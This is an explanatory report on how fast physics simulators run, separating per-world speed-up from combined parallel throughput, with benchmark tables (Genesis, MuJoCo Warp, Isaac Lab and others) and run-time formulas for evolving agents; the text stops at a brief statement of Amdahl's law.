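# Accelerated simulated time and the evolution of AI agents in virtual environments

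## What "faster than real time" means

A simulator is a computer program that calculates how a world changes from one moment to the next, such as how a robot's arm swings or where a dropped cube comes to rest. It runs faster than real time when it calculates events in less time than they would take in the physical world. If a computer needs a hundredth of a second to calculate one second of simulated events, the simulated world runs a hundred times faster than the physical one. Researchers train robots and other AI agents in simulators partly for this reason. Some writers suggest that evolution, which took billions of years to produce intelligent animals, might produce intelligent agents within days in a fast enough virtual world.

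The best-known speed claim is for Genesis, a free physics simulator for robotics that a group of university and industry researchers released in December 2024. Its tutorial *Parallel Simulation* reported more than 43 million steps per second on a desktop computer with a single RTX 4090 graphics card, and described this as "430,000 faster than real-time". By the same measure, three such cards would exceed a million times real time. Critics have disputed how representative the benchmark was, but even if one accepts the figure in full, no individual simulated world in that test ran anywhere near 430,000 times faster than reality.

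### Steps, copies and two kinds of speed

Simulated time advances in steps, which in robotics often last a hundredth of a second or less. At each step, the program takes the positions and velocities of all objects, works out the forces and contacts between them, and stores the positions and velocities for the next step. The documentation of MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, shows the simplest way to run a simulation, which is a short loop that calls the step function until the simulated clock reaches ten seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the loop runs a thousand times. Each step starts from the state the previous one produced, so it can't begin until that one has finished.

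A simulated second is thus just an increase of one in a number stored in memory. Some writers call fast simulation "time dilation", a term borrowed from relativity, where clocks that move at different speeds or sit in different gravity tick at different rates. Fast simulation does not involve that effect. Computer scientists also use the term in another sense. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues slowed the passage of time for an operating system by a set factor, so that the network attached to the machine appeared faster than it was.

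The standard name for the speed of one simulated world is the real-time factor, which Gazebo, another robot simulator, defines as the ratio of simulation time to real time. TU Dresden's *Simulation Speed in Gazebo* calculates it by multiplying the length of a step by the number of steps per second. Gazebo's default settings are steps of 0.001 seconds and a rate of 1,000 steps per second, which gives a factor of 1, so simulated time passes at the same rate as real time. This report calls this ratio the single-world speed-up, S. It is time acceleration in the strict sense. At S = 100, 100 seconds pass in the simulation for every second outside it. Longer steps raise S without faster computing, but they may reduce the quality of the simulation. For instance, a fast object can jump from one side of a thin wall to the other between two steps.

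There is another way to get more simulated time out of a computer, which is to run many worlds at once. A graphics processor has thousands of cores, and a single robot arm leaves almost all of them idle, according to Genesis World's *Parallel simulation*, the tutorial for the current version of Genesis. The simulator therefore holds thousands of copies of the same scene, each with its own arm in its own position, and moves them all forward by one step in a single pass. These world copies ("environments", in the language of the field) have no effect on one another. The simulated seconds in all N copies, added up per second of real time, give the combined speed-up:

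A = N × S

In car makers' simulations, the combined speed-up can be much larger than the speed-up of any single simulation. General Motors simulates roughly 100 years of human driving every day, according to *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), a report from Genesis AI, the company that makers of Genesis later founded. That is a combined speed-up of about 36,500, which 36,500 virtual cars could reach together with each running only in real time.

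The Genesis headline is a total of the same kind. Its 43 million steps per second are the sum over 30,000 copies of a scene with one robot arm, at 0.01 seconds a step. The conversion takes three lines:

- Steps per second in each copy: 43,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1,433
- Single-world speed-up: S = 1,433 × 0.01 ≈ 14.3
- Combined speed-up: A = 30,000 × 14.3 ≈ 430,000

Each arm's simulation ran about 14 times as fast as real time. The makers are open about this. The sample output in Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance* lists the total of 43,000,000 next to the 1,433.33 for each copy, and the current tutorial no longer compares the total with real time. Two more graphics cards, loaded in the same way, would raise N to 90,000 and therefore A to 1.29 million, but S would stay at 14.3.

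News reports mostly presented the combined figure as the speed of one world. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* added that an AI system could gain ten years of training experience in an hour. Slashdot's *New Physics Sim Trains Robots 430,000 Times Faster Than Reality*, which excerpts an Ars Technica article, quotes a similar claim by Nvidia researcher Jim Fan, a contributor to the project: "One hour of compute time gives a robot 10 years of training experience." The figures don't quite match, since 430,000 hours is 49 years. At the headline speed, each simulated robot gets only about 14 hours of experience per hour of computing. Fan's claim is still defensible if one neural network controls all the arms and learns from all of them, because that network gains their combined experience. It would be wrong for 30,000 separate agents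 that each learn only from their own 14 hours.

Heavier scenes, or more copies per processor, can push S below 1 while A stays above 1. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) timed seven simulators on one mid-range graphics card, measuring throughput as the total number of steps across all copies divided by the time taken. In its test of Genesis, 131,072 simulated copies of a robot arm moved towards random targets at once. Together they ran 11.1 million steps per second, or about 85 per copy. The combined speed-up was above 100,000, although each copy ran slower than real time.

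Simulators with detailed rooms, cameras and a large neural network in control are at the slow end of the scale. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran six simulated household robots on one graphics card and reached a combined 33 steps per second, just above the 30 needed for real time. Each robot managed only about 5.5 steps per second, so a single attempt at a task took longer than it would have in the real world.

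| Test | Measured by | Copies (N) | Combined speed-up (A) | Single-world speed-up (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, headline figure | Genesis | 30,000 | 430,000 | 14.3 |
| Robot arm, random movements | Zhang and colleagues | 131,072 | 111,000 | 0.85 |
| Household robot with cameras | Larchenko and colleagues | 6 | 1.1 | 0.18 |

Genesis AI, which makes Genesis, now reports far lower combined speed-ups for realistic work. It tests its robot-control models on hundreds of simulated tasks, with hundreds of attempts at each. One round of tests would take a real robot more than 200 hours but takes less than half an hour in simulation. That is a combined speed-up of at least about 400 times, a thousandth of the headline figure.

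### Learning and evolving

Whether A or S matters more depends on what we want the simulated agents to do. An agent's policy is the program that turns what it senses into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its many adjustable numbers, called weights. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search are two ways of finding good weights.

In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its world at each step, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the usual aim and method. The aim is to maximise the total reward, with later rewards discounted. To do this, an algorithm estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the agent's weights would raise the expected total, and moves the weights that way.

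Evolutionary search needs no gradient. It starts with a population of policies with different weights, runs each one in a simulated world, and gives each a score, called its fitness. For a walking robot, the fitness might be the distance covered in 20 seconds. Low-scoring policies tend to drop out, while high-scoring ones produce offspring, which are copies with small random changes to the weights. Some methods also mix the weights of two parents. Each round of scoring, selection and variation is a generation, and the offspring start the next one.

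In an artificial ecology, fitness is reproductive success rather than a score chosen by a programmer. Agents that find food and survive leave more descendants than agents that do not. Aaron Walsman, a researcher who works with populations of this kind, says in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that the agents have no learning signal: "the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

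Zheng, Cheng and Tan (2025) note in *EvoRL* that evolutionary methods use only an agent's total score at the end of an episode, so they cope well with rewards that come late or rarely. But they need many more simulated episodes than reinforcement learning, and they typically produce weaker policies than the best gradient-based methods.

Running simulations in parallel partly offsets this disadvantage. When each agent has its own world, its score does not depend on the others' scores, so all the tests in a generation can run at the same time. *EVOL* (2026), a paper on recommending sequences of lessons to learners, gives a small example in which a neural network scores 60 candidate sequences in one pass. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the speed-up from graphics processors to the number of worlds that run at once, and observe that traditional reinforcement learning was designed for only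 a few. A large population can use thousands of worlds without any change to the method.

A reinforcement learner can adjust its weights many times during one long episode, while an evolutionary method that scores whole lives cannot select anything until each life ends.

### How long an evolutionary run takes

Suppose a run lasts G generations of P individuals, and each individual lives for L simulated seconds before it gets its score. N copies of the world run in parallel, each with a single-world speed-up of S. Selecting parents and varying their weights takes another u real seconds per generation.

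One life then takes L/S seconds of real time. If there are at least as many copies as individuals, all the lives run at once. If there are fewer, the population has to go through in batches, and the number of batches is P/N rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈P/N⌉. The generations follow one another, since no offspring can exist before its parents have been through selection. The whole run therefore takes

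T = G × (⌈P/N⌉ × L/S + u)

Adding processors with the same load as the first raises N, which affects only ⌈P/N⌉, and that factor cannot fall below 1. Once every individual has its own world, more copies save no time, and the run still takes G × (L/S + u) seconds.

Below that point, the advertised figure is a fair guide. When the population fills its batches exactly, one generation's lives take P × L/A, so doubling A halves the time. A laboratory that tests a large population on short tasks with few processors is in this situation. But A does not measure how the simulated time is divided, so 600,000 seconds of experience could be 30,000 short lives or one life lasting a week.

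The first example leaves out u and has 30,000 short-lived agents, each in its own copy of a world that runs at the Genesis speed of S = 14.3. If each agent lives for 20 simulated seconds, a generation takes 1.4 real seconds and 1,000 generations take about 23 minutes. In that time the population accumulates 600 million seconds of experience, or 19 years. This is extraordinarily fast for an agent that has to learn to walk or to reach for a block, and the description "430,000 times real time" would not mislead the person running the experiment.

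If each agent lives for 20 years, roughly the time a human takes to grow up, one generation takes 1.4 years of real time and a thousand generations take 1,400 years. Adding processors that run their worlds at the same S would allow a larger population but would not shorten this time. Even one-day lives make the method slow, taking 1.7 hours per generation and about 70 days for a thousand generations.

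With a true single-world speed-up of one million, a life of 20 years would pass in about 10 minutes, and 1,000 generations in just over a week. The idea that fast simulators could produce evolution within days depends on the unstated assumption of such a speed-up, as do stories of simulated civilisations that live through centuries in a few hours.

The formula leaves out several ways an experimenter might save time. S depends partly on N, because a processor running fewer copies may step each one faster, up to the speed of a single world on that hardware. A larger population may also produce good variants in fewer generations, though how many fewer depends on the problem. Some long lives can be split into parts that run at the same time. If an agent's fitness is its average score on a thousand separate tasks, a thousand copies of the agent can take one task each, which reduces L to the length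 of a task. This fails where later events depend on earlier ones, as when an agent must grow, learn a language or live with the consequences of its own decisions. An experimenter who could predict the outcome of such a life from its first minutes could stop it early, but predicting it reliably would require some knowledge of what makes an agent succeed.

Real runs also take longer than the formula predicts, because it assumes that every individual lives equally long, whereas in practice a batch has to wait for its slowest member. Larchenko and colleagues found that such waiting wasted 45 to 48 per cent of the steps in the standard evaluation software for their household robots, and they recovered much of the loss by starting a new episode in each copy as soon as the old one ended. Evolutionary methods can similarly replace individuals one at a time instead of in fixed generations. This keeps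 the processors busy, but a line of a thousand successive ancestors still needs a thousand evaluations in a row.

The term u can also matter when lives are short. One second of selection and variation per generation would add 17 minutes to the 23-minute run above. Zheng and colleagues report that this work often runs on the computer's ordinary processor, or in inefficient code, and slows the whole procedure down. They moved it to the graphics processor along with the simulation. When lives last 20 years, such savings make little difference, and only a higher S can shorten the time each life takes to simulate. With steps of 0.01 seconds, an S of one million would require a world to complete a step every 10 nanoseconds, including the time its inhabitants need to decide what to do, whereas the Genesis test took about 700,000 nanoseconds per step.

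## What simulator benchmarks have measured

An ordinary processor can step a simulated humanoid robot in about a third of the 700,000 nanoseconds that each step took in the Genesis test. The test made up for its slow steps by running many copies at once. Other benchmarks have timed robots that move, touch things, use cameras and learn. Their combined speed-ups range from less than one to more than 100,000.

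### How a graphics processor runs thousands of worlds

An ordinary processor has a few fast cores that can each follow their own instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) has many slower cores, which work best when they all carry out the same instruction on different data. This suits simulating many copies of one scene, because every copy needs the same calculation on different numbers. The simulator keeps those numbers in large arrays. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), a report on a framework for training simulated robots, describes arrays whose first index identifies the robot, with one or more robots per copy, so a single command can read or set the joints of all of them.

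A step then consists of a series of small programs, each run over all copies. Launching these programs takes time, but hardly more for ten thousand copies than for ten. MuJoCo's developers advise users of MuJoCo Warp, their version for Nvidia's GPUs, to record the whole series once and replay it, which is usually much faster than launching each program separately.

Besides simulating physics, the training loop has to run the agent's policy to choose an action at every step. In older set-ups, the physics ran on the CPU and the policy's neural network on the GPU, so positions and actions had to be copied between them thousands of times a minute. Isaac Gym, which Nvidia released in 2021 and later replaced with Isaac Lab, kept the physics, observations, rewards and policy in the GPU's memory, and training times fell from days to hours. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) cites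 a task in which a robot hand turns a cube. OpenAI had trained it for 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs, and Isaac Gym reproduced the result in under an hour on one GPU.

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) nearly isolated the effect of batching by comparing two driving simulators that used the same physics solver on the same GPU. In the older one, a Python program handled the cars one by one, and throughput stayed at 152 to 174 car-steps per second no matter how many worlds were added. In the newer one, array operations handled the controls, observations and rewards of all cars, and throughput reached 19,250 car-steps per second, 127 times as much. The two simulators also had different vehicle models and training software, so batching may not explain the entire gain. But the older simulator's throughput did not rise with the number of worlds, which suggests that the Python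 loop, not the physics, limited its speed.

### The Genesis dispute

Stone Tao, a lead author of the competing simulator ManiSkill, objected to the Genesis figure in a blog post in December 2024. Tao pointed out that the arm in the test was idle most of the time, that the test did not check whether parts of the robot hit each other, and that it solved the physics coarsely. Tao measured 0.29 million steps per second, about 150 times lower.

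Some readers took this to mean that the makers had rigged the comparison. On the forum Hacker News, pipe2devnull complained that the arm wasn't moving, and another user said that Genesis had simulated much simpler scenes than its rivals. Tao disagreed, replying that the makers had probably run the same scenes in every simulator, but that the tests were "not indicative of anything useful".

The makers of Genesis responded with a longer report and published their test scripts. They confirmed that the release figure came from an arm in a static setting. They ran new tests on the same model of graphics card, covering arms with self-collision on and off, arms moving at random, four-legged robots, and hands grasping balls, cubes and jointed objects. The report also addresses the claim that Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised.

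Tao then marked the old numbers as outdated and passed on new ones of 43 million steps per second with self-collision on and 27 million with random actions. If these tests again used 30,000 copies and 0.01-second steps, random actions lower A from 430,000 to 270,000 and S from 14.3 to 9.

On this evidence, Tao's figure of 0.29 million was not a fair estimate of what the arm test could reach. Self-collision barely reduced the arm test's throughput, while movement reduced it by more than a third. Tao's broader objection still holds, because an arm moving through empty air touches nothing, and most useful behaviour involves touching something. Abuelsamen notes that the introductory page of the Genesis code now gives no throughput figure.

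### Seven simulators on one card

Simulators can be compared more fairly on the same machine under the same rules. Zhang and colleagues ran all seven simulators in their benchmark, GPUSimBench, on an RTX 5070 with 12 gigabytes of memory, using steps of 0.01 seconds and no rendering. In the test with randomly moving arms, self-collision was on wherever the simulator supported it. The researchers ran as many copies as each simulator could handle, with 100 steps to warm up, and timed the next 1,000. The table gives each simulator's throughput at that maximum number of copies and the resulting speed-up.

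| Simulator | Copies (N) | Total steps per second | Combined speed-up (A) | Single-world speed-up (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 131,072 | 11,124,000 | 111,000 | 0.85 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 3,541,000 | 35,400 | 0.07 |
| MJX | 524,288 | 1,905,000 | 19,100 | 0.04 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 1,851,000 | 18,500 | 0.56 |
| ManiSkill | 32,768 | 149,000 | 1,490 | 0.05 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 131,072 | 135,000 | 1,350 | 0.01 |

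Madrona, the seventh simulator, does not support the arm. In all the others, each arm moved more slowly than a real one would. MuJoCo Warp ran over half a million arms at once, each at about a fifteenth of real-time speed.

Some of the differences probably come from software and settings rather than physics. MuJoCo Playground and MJX (an earlier GPU version of MuJoCo) share a physics engine, yet MJX was 14 times as fast. An ordinary processor can also reach speeds comparable to those in the lower half of the table. *MuJoCoUni* (2026) reports about 410,000 steps per second for the same model of arm on 16 processor threads, although its settings differed from those of GPUSimBench.

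The values of S in the table are for the largest batch. Each copy runs faster when there are fewer copies, and Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LocoMuJoCo*. They timed simulations of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with full self-collision, on an RTX 4090 and on an ordinary desktop processor. Each step they timed covers 0.02 seconds of simulated time in four physics steps and includes the robot's observations and reward.

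| Hardware | Copies (N) | Total steps per second | Combined speed-up (A) | Single-world speed-up (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 1 | 1,126 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary processor | 8 | 8,296 | 166 | 20.7 |
| GPU | 1 | 402 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| GPU | 1,024 | 185,070 | 3,700 | 3.6 |
| GPU | 4,096 | 338,543 | 6,770 | 1.7 |
| GPU | 8,192 | 377,642 | 7,550 | 0.9 |

Going from 4,096 to 8,192 copies raised total throughput by 12 per cent and nearly halved the speed of each world. Benchmarks that maximise throughput therefore run near the lowest S. The fastest single world ran on the ordinary processor, which fits the advice of MuJoCo's developers, who built MuJoCo Warp to maximise the total number of steps and the original MuJoCo to minimise the time per step.

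### The cost of contact

GPUSimBench also includes a scene with no robot, in which a stack of 27 cubes falls to the ground. Genesis could run at most 2,048 copies of it, at a total of 22,340 steps per second, about 500 times fewer than with the arm, for an A of 223 and an S of 0.11. Isaac Lab was six times slower than Genesis on the arm but 21 times faster on the cubes, with 471,890 steps per second and an S of 1.15. MuJoCo Playground completed about 30 steps per second across 256 copies, so even its combined speed-up was only 0.3.

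There are 351 pairs of cubes that might touch, and each cube can also touch the ground. The forces in a stack depend on one another, since a cube at the bottom carries the weight of those above it. Many simulators therefore start from a rough guess at the forces and improve it over several rounds. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) compares this approach, as used in MuJoCo Warp, with a simpler method that calculates each contact separately. In tests with 512 copies of a scene of stacked cubes, capsules and spheres, MuJoCo Warp's time per step often grew faster than the number of contacts. The simpler method's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of contacts, and its steps took about a third as long.

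Contacts also take up memory. GPU simulators usually reserve space for them in advance, and in MuJoCo Warp both memory use and computing time grow with the space reserved. If a scene produces more contacts than the user allowed for, the results become unreliable. MuJoCo Warp can skip objects that have come to rest, which reduces computing time when little in the scene is moving.

How much self-collision slows a simulation depends on the program. At every step, MJX checks all 502 pairs of parts on the humanoid that might collide, while MuJoCo Warp first discards the pairs that are far apart. When Al-Hafez and colleagues allowed only contacts between the feet and the floor, MJX ran up to 9.4 times faster, but MuJoCo Warp gained less than 5 per cent. With full self-collision, MJX's throughput fell from 10,649 steps per second with 1,024 copies to 7,574 with 8,192.

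Soft materials slow simulation down even more. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for surgical robots, which has to handle tissue, blood and thread as well as rigid tools. On an RTX 4090, it ran 2.03 million steps per second for 8,192 copies of a cart-pole, a cart with a hinged pole on top that is a standard beginner's exercise in control. When the task was to push a soft object, it reached 8,860 steps per second on the same card, 229 times slower, and running more than about 512 copies brought no further gain. Both tests used zero actions. The figures are reported without the length of a step, so they cannot be converted into A or S.

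Living bodies are also demanding to simulate because they need short time steps. The simulation of a human skeleton and its muscles in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) needs steps of 0.002 seconds to remain stable. At the same number of steps per second, it would accumulate simulated time a fifth as fast as the arms in GPUSimBench.

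Simulations also run more slowly when agents share a world. When Zhu and colleagues put 16 cars in each of 256 driving worlds, they measured 19,250 car-steps per second. With the same number of cars in separate worlds, they measured 41,742, because the simulator no longer had to handle collisions between cars.

### Accuracy and repeatability

A simulator can be fast because it calculates the physics inaccurately, so Zhang and colleagues also built a physical test. They rolled a steel ball down a wooden slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide, and recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds. After measuring the friction, bounciness and weight of the real objects, they ran the real experiment 16 times and compared the results with 16 copies in each simulator.

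To compare two layouts of n cubes, with positions x and y, they match the cubes one to one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and take the average:

W = min over all matchings π of (1/n) × Σ ‖xᵢ − y_π(i)‖

The comparison with reality pooled the cubes from all 16 trials and all 16 copies. ManiSkill came closest, with an average error of 2.5 centimetres. MuJoCo Playground, MJX, MuJoCo Warp, Genesis and Isaac Lab followed with errors of 3.4 to 5.4 centimetres. Madrona was off by more than two metres because its cubes met too little friction and kept sliding. It had the highest throughput in the falling-cubes test, at 481,080 steps per second.

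The researchers then tested whether each simulator gave consistent results from identical starting conditions with no deliberate randomness. Genesis and MJX gave the same result in every copy and every run. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, the copies within a run differed by more than four centimetres on average, but repeating the run gave the same set of results. In MuJoCo Playground, the copies within a run matched, but the results changed between runs. In MuJoCo Warp and Madrona, results varied between both copies and runs.

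Zhang and colleagues trace these differences to rounding. Computers round decimal numbers, so the sum of many small forces depends slightly on the order in which they are added. On a GPU, that order can change with the timing of the cores. Collisions magnify the error, since a cube that is slightly further left may topple the other way.

Repeatable results are easier to check, but they are not necessarily more realistic. Real cubes scatter differently each time, so 16 identical simulated copies, which all repeat a single layout, can never fully match a varied set of real ones. Part of the error of Genesis and MJX may come from this mismatch rather than from faulty physics. The test also covers only one scene on one machine.

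Simplified physics can change what agents learn. GPUDrive, a driving simulator, exceeds a million steps per second because its cars follow simple geometric rules, without suspension or skidding tyres. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy under rules of this kind and another in fuller physics, using the same roads and rewards. The policy trained under the simple rules brought every car to its goal in its own simulator, but only 47.3 per cent in fuller physics. The policy trained in fuller physics reached the goal 99.5 per cent of the time under the simple rules, but nearly half of its cars collided there.

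### Cameras and learning

The tests so far gave agents their surroundings as numbers, such as joint angles. If an agent has to see, the computer must draw an image at every step. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) timed a single humanoid robot doing household tasks with a whole-body controller in the loop. The simulation ran at 7 to 11 times real time without images, and at 4 to 6 times with three cameras of only 84 by 84 pixels. In large batches, ManiSkill draws more than 30,000 frames per second on an RTX 4090, according to Abuelsamen, but its makers don't give the number of copies for that figure, so S is unknown.

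Image quality also affects benchmark results. ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking* reports higher speeds than Isaac Lab in most settings of a cart-pole task, but cautions that the comparison is not like for like, because Isaac Lab traces simulated rays of light through the scene while ManiSkill used another rendering technique, rasterisation.

Learning adds computing time to the simulation. Al-Hafez and colleagues report a full training run in which a humanoid learned to imitate 40 recorded human movements. The run used 4,096 copies and 153 million steps of 0.02 seconds, and it took about 50 minutes on one professional graphics card. It averaged 51,000 steps per second, compared with 339,000 for stepping alone in their speed test, which used a different card. The policy gained 35 days of experience in total, a combined speed-up of about 1,000, but each copy simulated only 12 and a half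 minutes, a single-world speed-up of about 0.25.

In light scenes, learning can take up most of the time. Abuelsamen notes that in MuJoCo Playground's breakdown of a training run, physics takes only a few per cent of the time and updating the policy takes most of the rest. A faster physics engine would barely shorten such a run. Ou and colleagues found the reverse in heavy scenes. Training on most of their soft-body, fluid and surgical tasks ran almost as fast as stepping the simulation without learning, because the physics already took nearly all the time.

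Published figures often mix these cases. Isaac Gym simulated a robot hand at 150,000 steps per second on one GPU with 16,384 copies. That figure includes observations and rewards but not learning. If each step lasted a sixtieth of a second, the standard setting for that task, then A was 2,500 and S was 0.15. Isaac Lab's figure for a robot hand, more than 900,000 steps per second, does include learning, but it took eight GPUs. Abuelsamen argues that a throughput figure means little without the number of copies, the type of GPU, the length of a step, the effort put into solving contacts, and whether the figure includes rendering and learning. Of 47 research papers on robot hands that name a simulator of this type, 19 do not give the number of copies.

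How demanding a no-action test is depends on the robot. An arm bolted to a table stays put when it receives no commands, which is why Tao considered the Genesis test too easy. A two-legged robot without commands falls over, and the simulator has to reset it to standing. MJLab (2025), a robot-training framework that publishes nightly speed tests with zero actions, describes this as a worst case because of the frequent resets.

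### What throughput cannot show about evolution

A benchmark supplies N and S in the formula for the length of an evolutionary run, T = G × (⌈P/N⌉ × L/S + u). The best pair of values depends on the size of the population and how long its members live. With the humanoid figures from Al-Hafez and colleagues, and leaving out the time for policies and selection, a population of 8,192 robots that live for 20 seconds each would take about 22 seconds per generation if all copies ran at once. Running them in batches of 1,024 would take 44 seconds in total, even though each robot runs almost four times as fast, so the setting with the highest throughput is the better choice in this case.

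Total throughput is the wrong measure for simulating long lives. A single humanoid life of 20 years would take 21.7 years in the full GPU batch but under 11 months on the ordinary processor, even though the processor's total throughput is more than 300 times lower.

Benchmarks also time nearly identical copies, whereas evolution depends on differences between agents. In reinforcement learning, one network usually controls all the robots, so the GPU can apply one set of weights to thousands of observations. A population of 8,192 different networks requires 8,192 sets of weights, which take up more memory and take longer to read. None of the speed tests above measured the extra memory or time.

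If bodies evolve as well as brains, the simulator has to build each new body. MuJoCo's developers recommend recompiling the model after the body changes, which in MuJoCo Warp takes one CPU call per variant. A generation of 8,192 new bodies would need 8,192 calls, although some properties can be changed without recompiling. Isaac Lab also sets masses, friction and joint properties through the CPU. This work counts toward u, which throughput tests leave out.

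The speed of a run may also change as the agents improve, so a test with random or zero actions mostly measures the first generation. Arms that move at random rarely hold anything, but a population that evolves to pick up cubes will spend much of its time in contact with them, and S may fall as fitness rises. For walking robots, S could rise, since good walkers fall less and need fewer resets.

Throughput also doesn't measure how much an agent gains from each step. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained one humanoid with three learning algorithms, using the same simulator, reward and 13 recorded movements, and the final average scores were about 1,530, 1,260 and 1,080. For evolution, the corresponding unknown is G, the number of generations a given ability takes to appear.

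## What limits the speed of a single simulated world

However many generations an ability takes to evolve, the real time that each life takes depends on S, which is the product of two numbers:

S = Δt × r

Here Δt is the length of a time step in simulated seconds, and r is the number of steps that one world completes per real second. The physics of the simulated world limits Δt, and the hardware limits r.

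### How long a step can be

Robots touch hard things, and hard contacts need short steps. A common way to simulate a contact is to treat it as a very stiff spring that pushes the two objects apart. Suppose a robot's foot of mass m has sunk a distance x into a floor of stiffness k. At each step, a simple simulator works out the spring's force from the current position, updates the foot's velocity v, and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

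- v_new = v − Δt × (k/m) × x
- x_new = x + Δt × v_new

If the step is too long, the foot moves so far in one step that the spring throws it back faster than it arrived, and the error grows until the numbers mean nothing. The calculation is stable only if

Δt < 2 × √(m/k)

For a foot of 1 kilogram and a floor stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre, the time step limit is 0.002 seconds. With steps of 0.004 seconds, the bounce grows about 14-fold every step. Steps of 0.01 seconds would need a floor at least 25 times softer, and a 50-kilogram robot standing on that foot would sink more than a centimetre into the softer floor.

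Implicit methods get around this limit by calculating forces from the positions at the end of each step rather than the start. They allow longer steps, but they have to solve a set of equations at each step and tend to damp out fast movements.

Waves impose a similar limit. A simulator that divides space into a grid usually passes information only between neighbouring cells, so a wave must not cross more than about one cell per step. On a three-dimensional grid with cells of width Δx and a wave speed of c, the simplest methods need

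Δt ≤ Δx / (c × √3)

A simulation of sound travelling at 340 metres per second through a room divided into one-centimetre cells can advance by at most 17 microseconds per step, so it needs about 59,000 steps per simulated second. Halving the width of the cells halves the maximum step and multiplies the number of cells by eight, so each simulated second takes 16 times as much computation.

Simulations of atoms need far shorter steps. Molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces between atoms and moves them accordingly, uses steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a simulated nanosecond takes a million steps. *Score dynamics* (2023) explains that researchers can lengthen the steps by merging groups of atoms into heavier grains, which vibrate more slowly. This can extend the simulated time more than a hundredfold, according to *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024), but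 the simulation no longer represents individual atoms.

The same formulas allow higher speeds for models of the climate and the universe, because these models can take longer steps. Climate cells 100 kilometres wide are ten million times wider than those in the room, so the step can also be ten million times longer, or 170 seconds. To run a million times faster than reality, such a model needs only about 5,900 steps per second. Many climate models treat the fastest waves implicitly and take steps of around half an hour, which lowers the requirement to about 560 per second. A coarse model can reach that rate, but detailed models need so much computation per step that they fall far short. A cosmological simulation that covers the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang in 10,000 steps has an S of about 12 billion, even if each step takes an hour to calculate.

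An agent that moves like an animal could not live in such a world, because everything it does would have to happen between two steps. An agent that acts 50 times per simulated second needs steps of 0.02 seconds or less. The designer of an abstract world can declare that one turn lasts a day, which raises S enormously, but the agents make no more decisions per real second than before.

### How long a step takes

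Processors can share the work within a step, such as the force calculations in a molecular simulation, but they cannot share out the sequence of steps, as *Computational molecular engineering as an emerging technology in process engineering* (2013) points out. Some methods partly overcome this limit by guessing later states and then correcting the guesses, but they work poorly where small errors grow quickly, as in collisions. The speed of a single world therefore depends on latency, the time one step takes from start to finish.

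Part of that time goes into launching the small programs that make up a step on a GPU. According to Genesis World's profiling guide, this can leave gaps in which the GPU sits idle until the CPU launches the next program. These gaps can take up most of the step in a single world but should be negligible in large batches. In the humanoid tests by Al-Hafez and colleagues, a step on the GPU took only about nine times as long for 8,192 robots as for one.

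Data also has to reach the processor. A number takes roughly 100 nanoseconds to arrive from main memory, which is about 300 clock cycles for a 3 GHz processor. Memory on the chip is much faster but holds less. The chip maker Cerebras builds its Wafer-Scale Engine, a single processor made from an entire silicon wafer, around on-chip memory. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes the third version, which has 900,000 cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory beside it.

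The contact solver also works in sequence. Each round of improving the forces needs the previous round's result, so extra cores cannot run the rounds in parallel. Using fewer rounds makes a step faster, but MuJoCo's developers warn that too few can make the simulation inaccurate or unstable. In MuJoCo Warp, the solver can stop early once the forces have settled in every world in the batch, so one world with a pile of objects that is hard to solve may delay thousands of others.

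If a world is too large for one chip, the chips must exchange positions and forces at every step. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built only for molecular dynamics, has an unusually fast network. Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, measured 55 nanoseconds for a short message between neighbouring chips, plus about 34 for each further chip. InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network, typically takes about 1,000 nanoseconds. These delays shrink much more slowly than computing power grows. From Anton 2 to Anton 3, each chip's peak rate of force calculations rose 24-fold, while the delay between neighbours fell only from 99 to 55 nanoseconds.

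Adding processors to a world of fixed size therefore eventually stops helping. In *The Role of Interfacial Tension in Direct Numerical Simulations of Drop-Film Interaction* (2026), a simulation of liquid drops ran well on up to four processors, but from 16 onwards the further speed-up was negligible. When the world instead grew with the number of processors, so that each processor always had the same number of cells, the same program took only 21 per cent longer per cycle on 512 processors than on one.

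Until about 2005, faster processor clocks kept raising r without any of these complications. In *Breaking the mold*, Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) trace the speed record for molecular dynamics back to 1964, when one step with a few hundred atoms took 40 seconds. From 1970 to 2005, the record rose about tenfold per decade, roughly in line with clock frequency. Then heat limited clock speeds to around 3 GHz. Since 2010, the fastest simulations on ordinary processors and GPUs have stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps per second, although researchers have been able to simulate more and more atoms.

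### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967. If a share p of a task's running time can go n times faster, and the rest stays as it is, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

However large n becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

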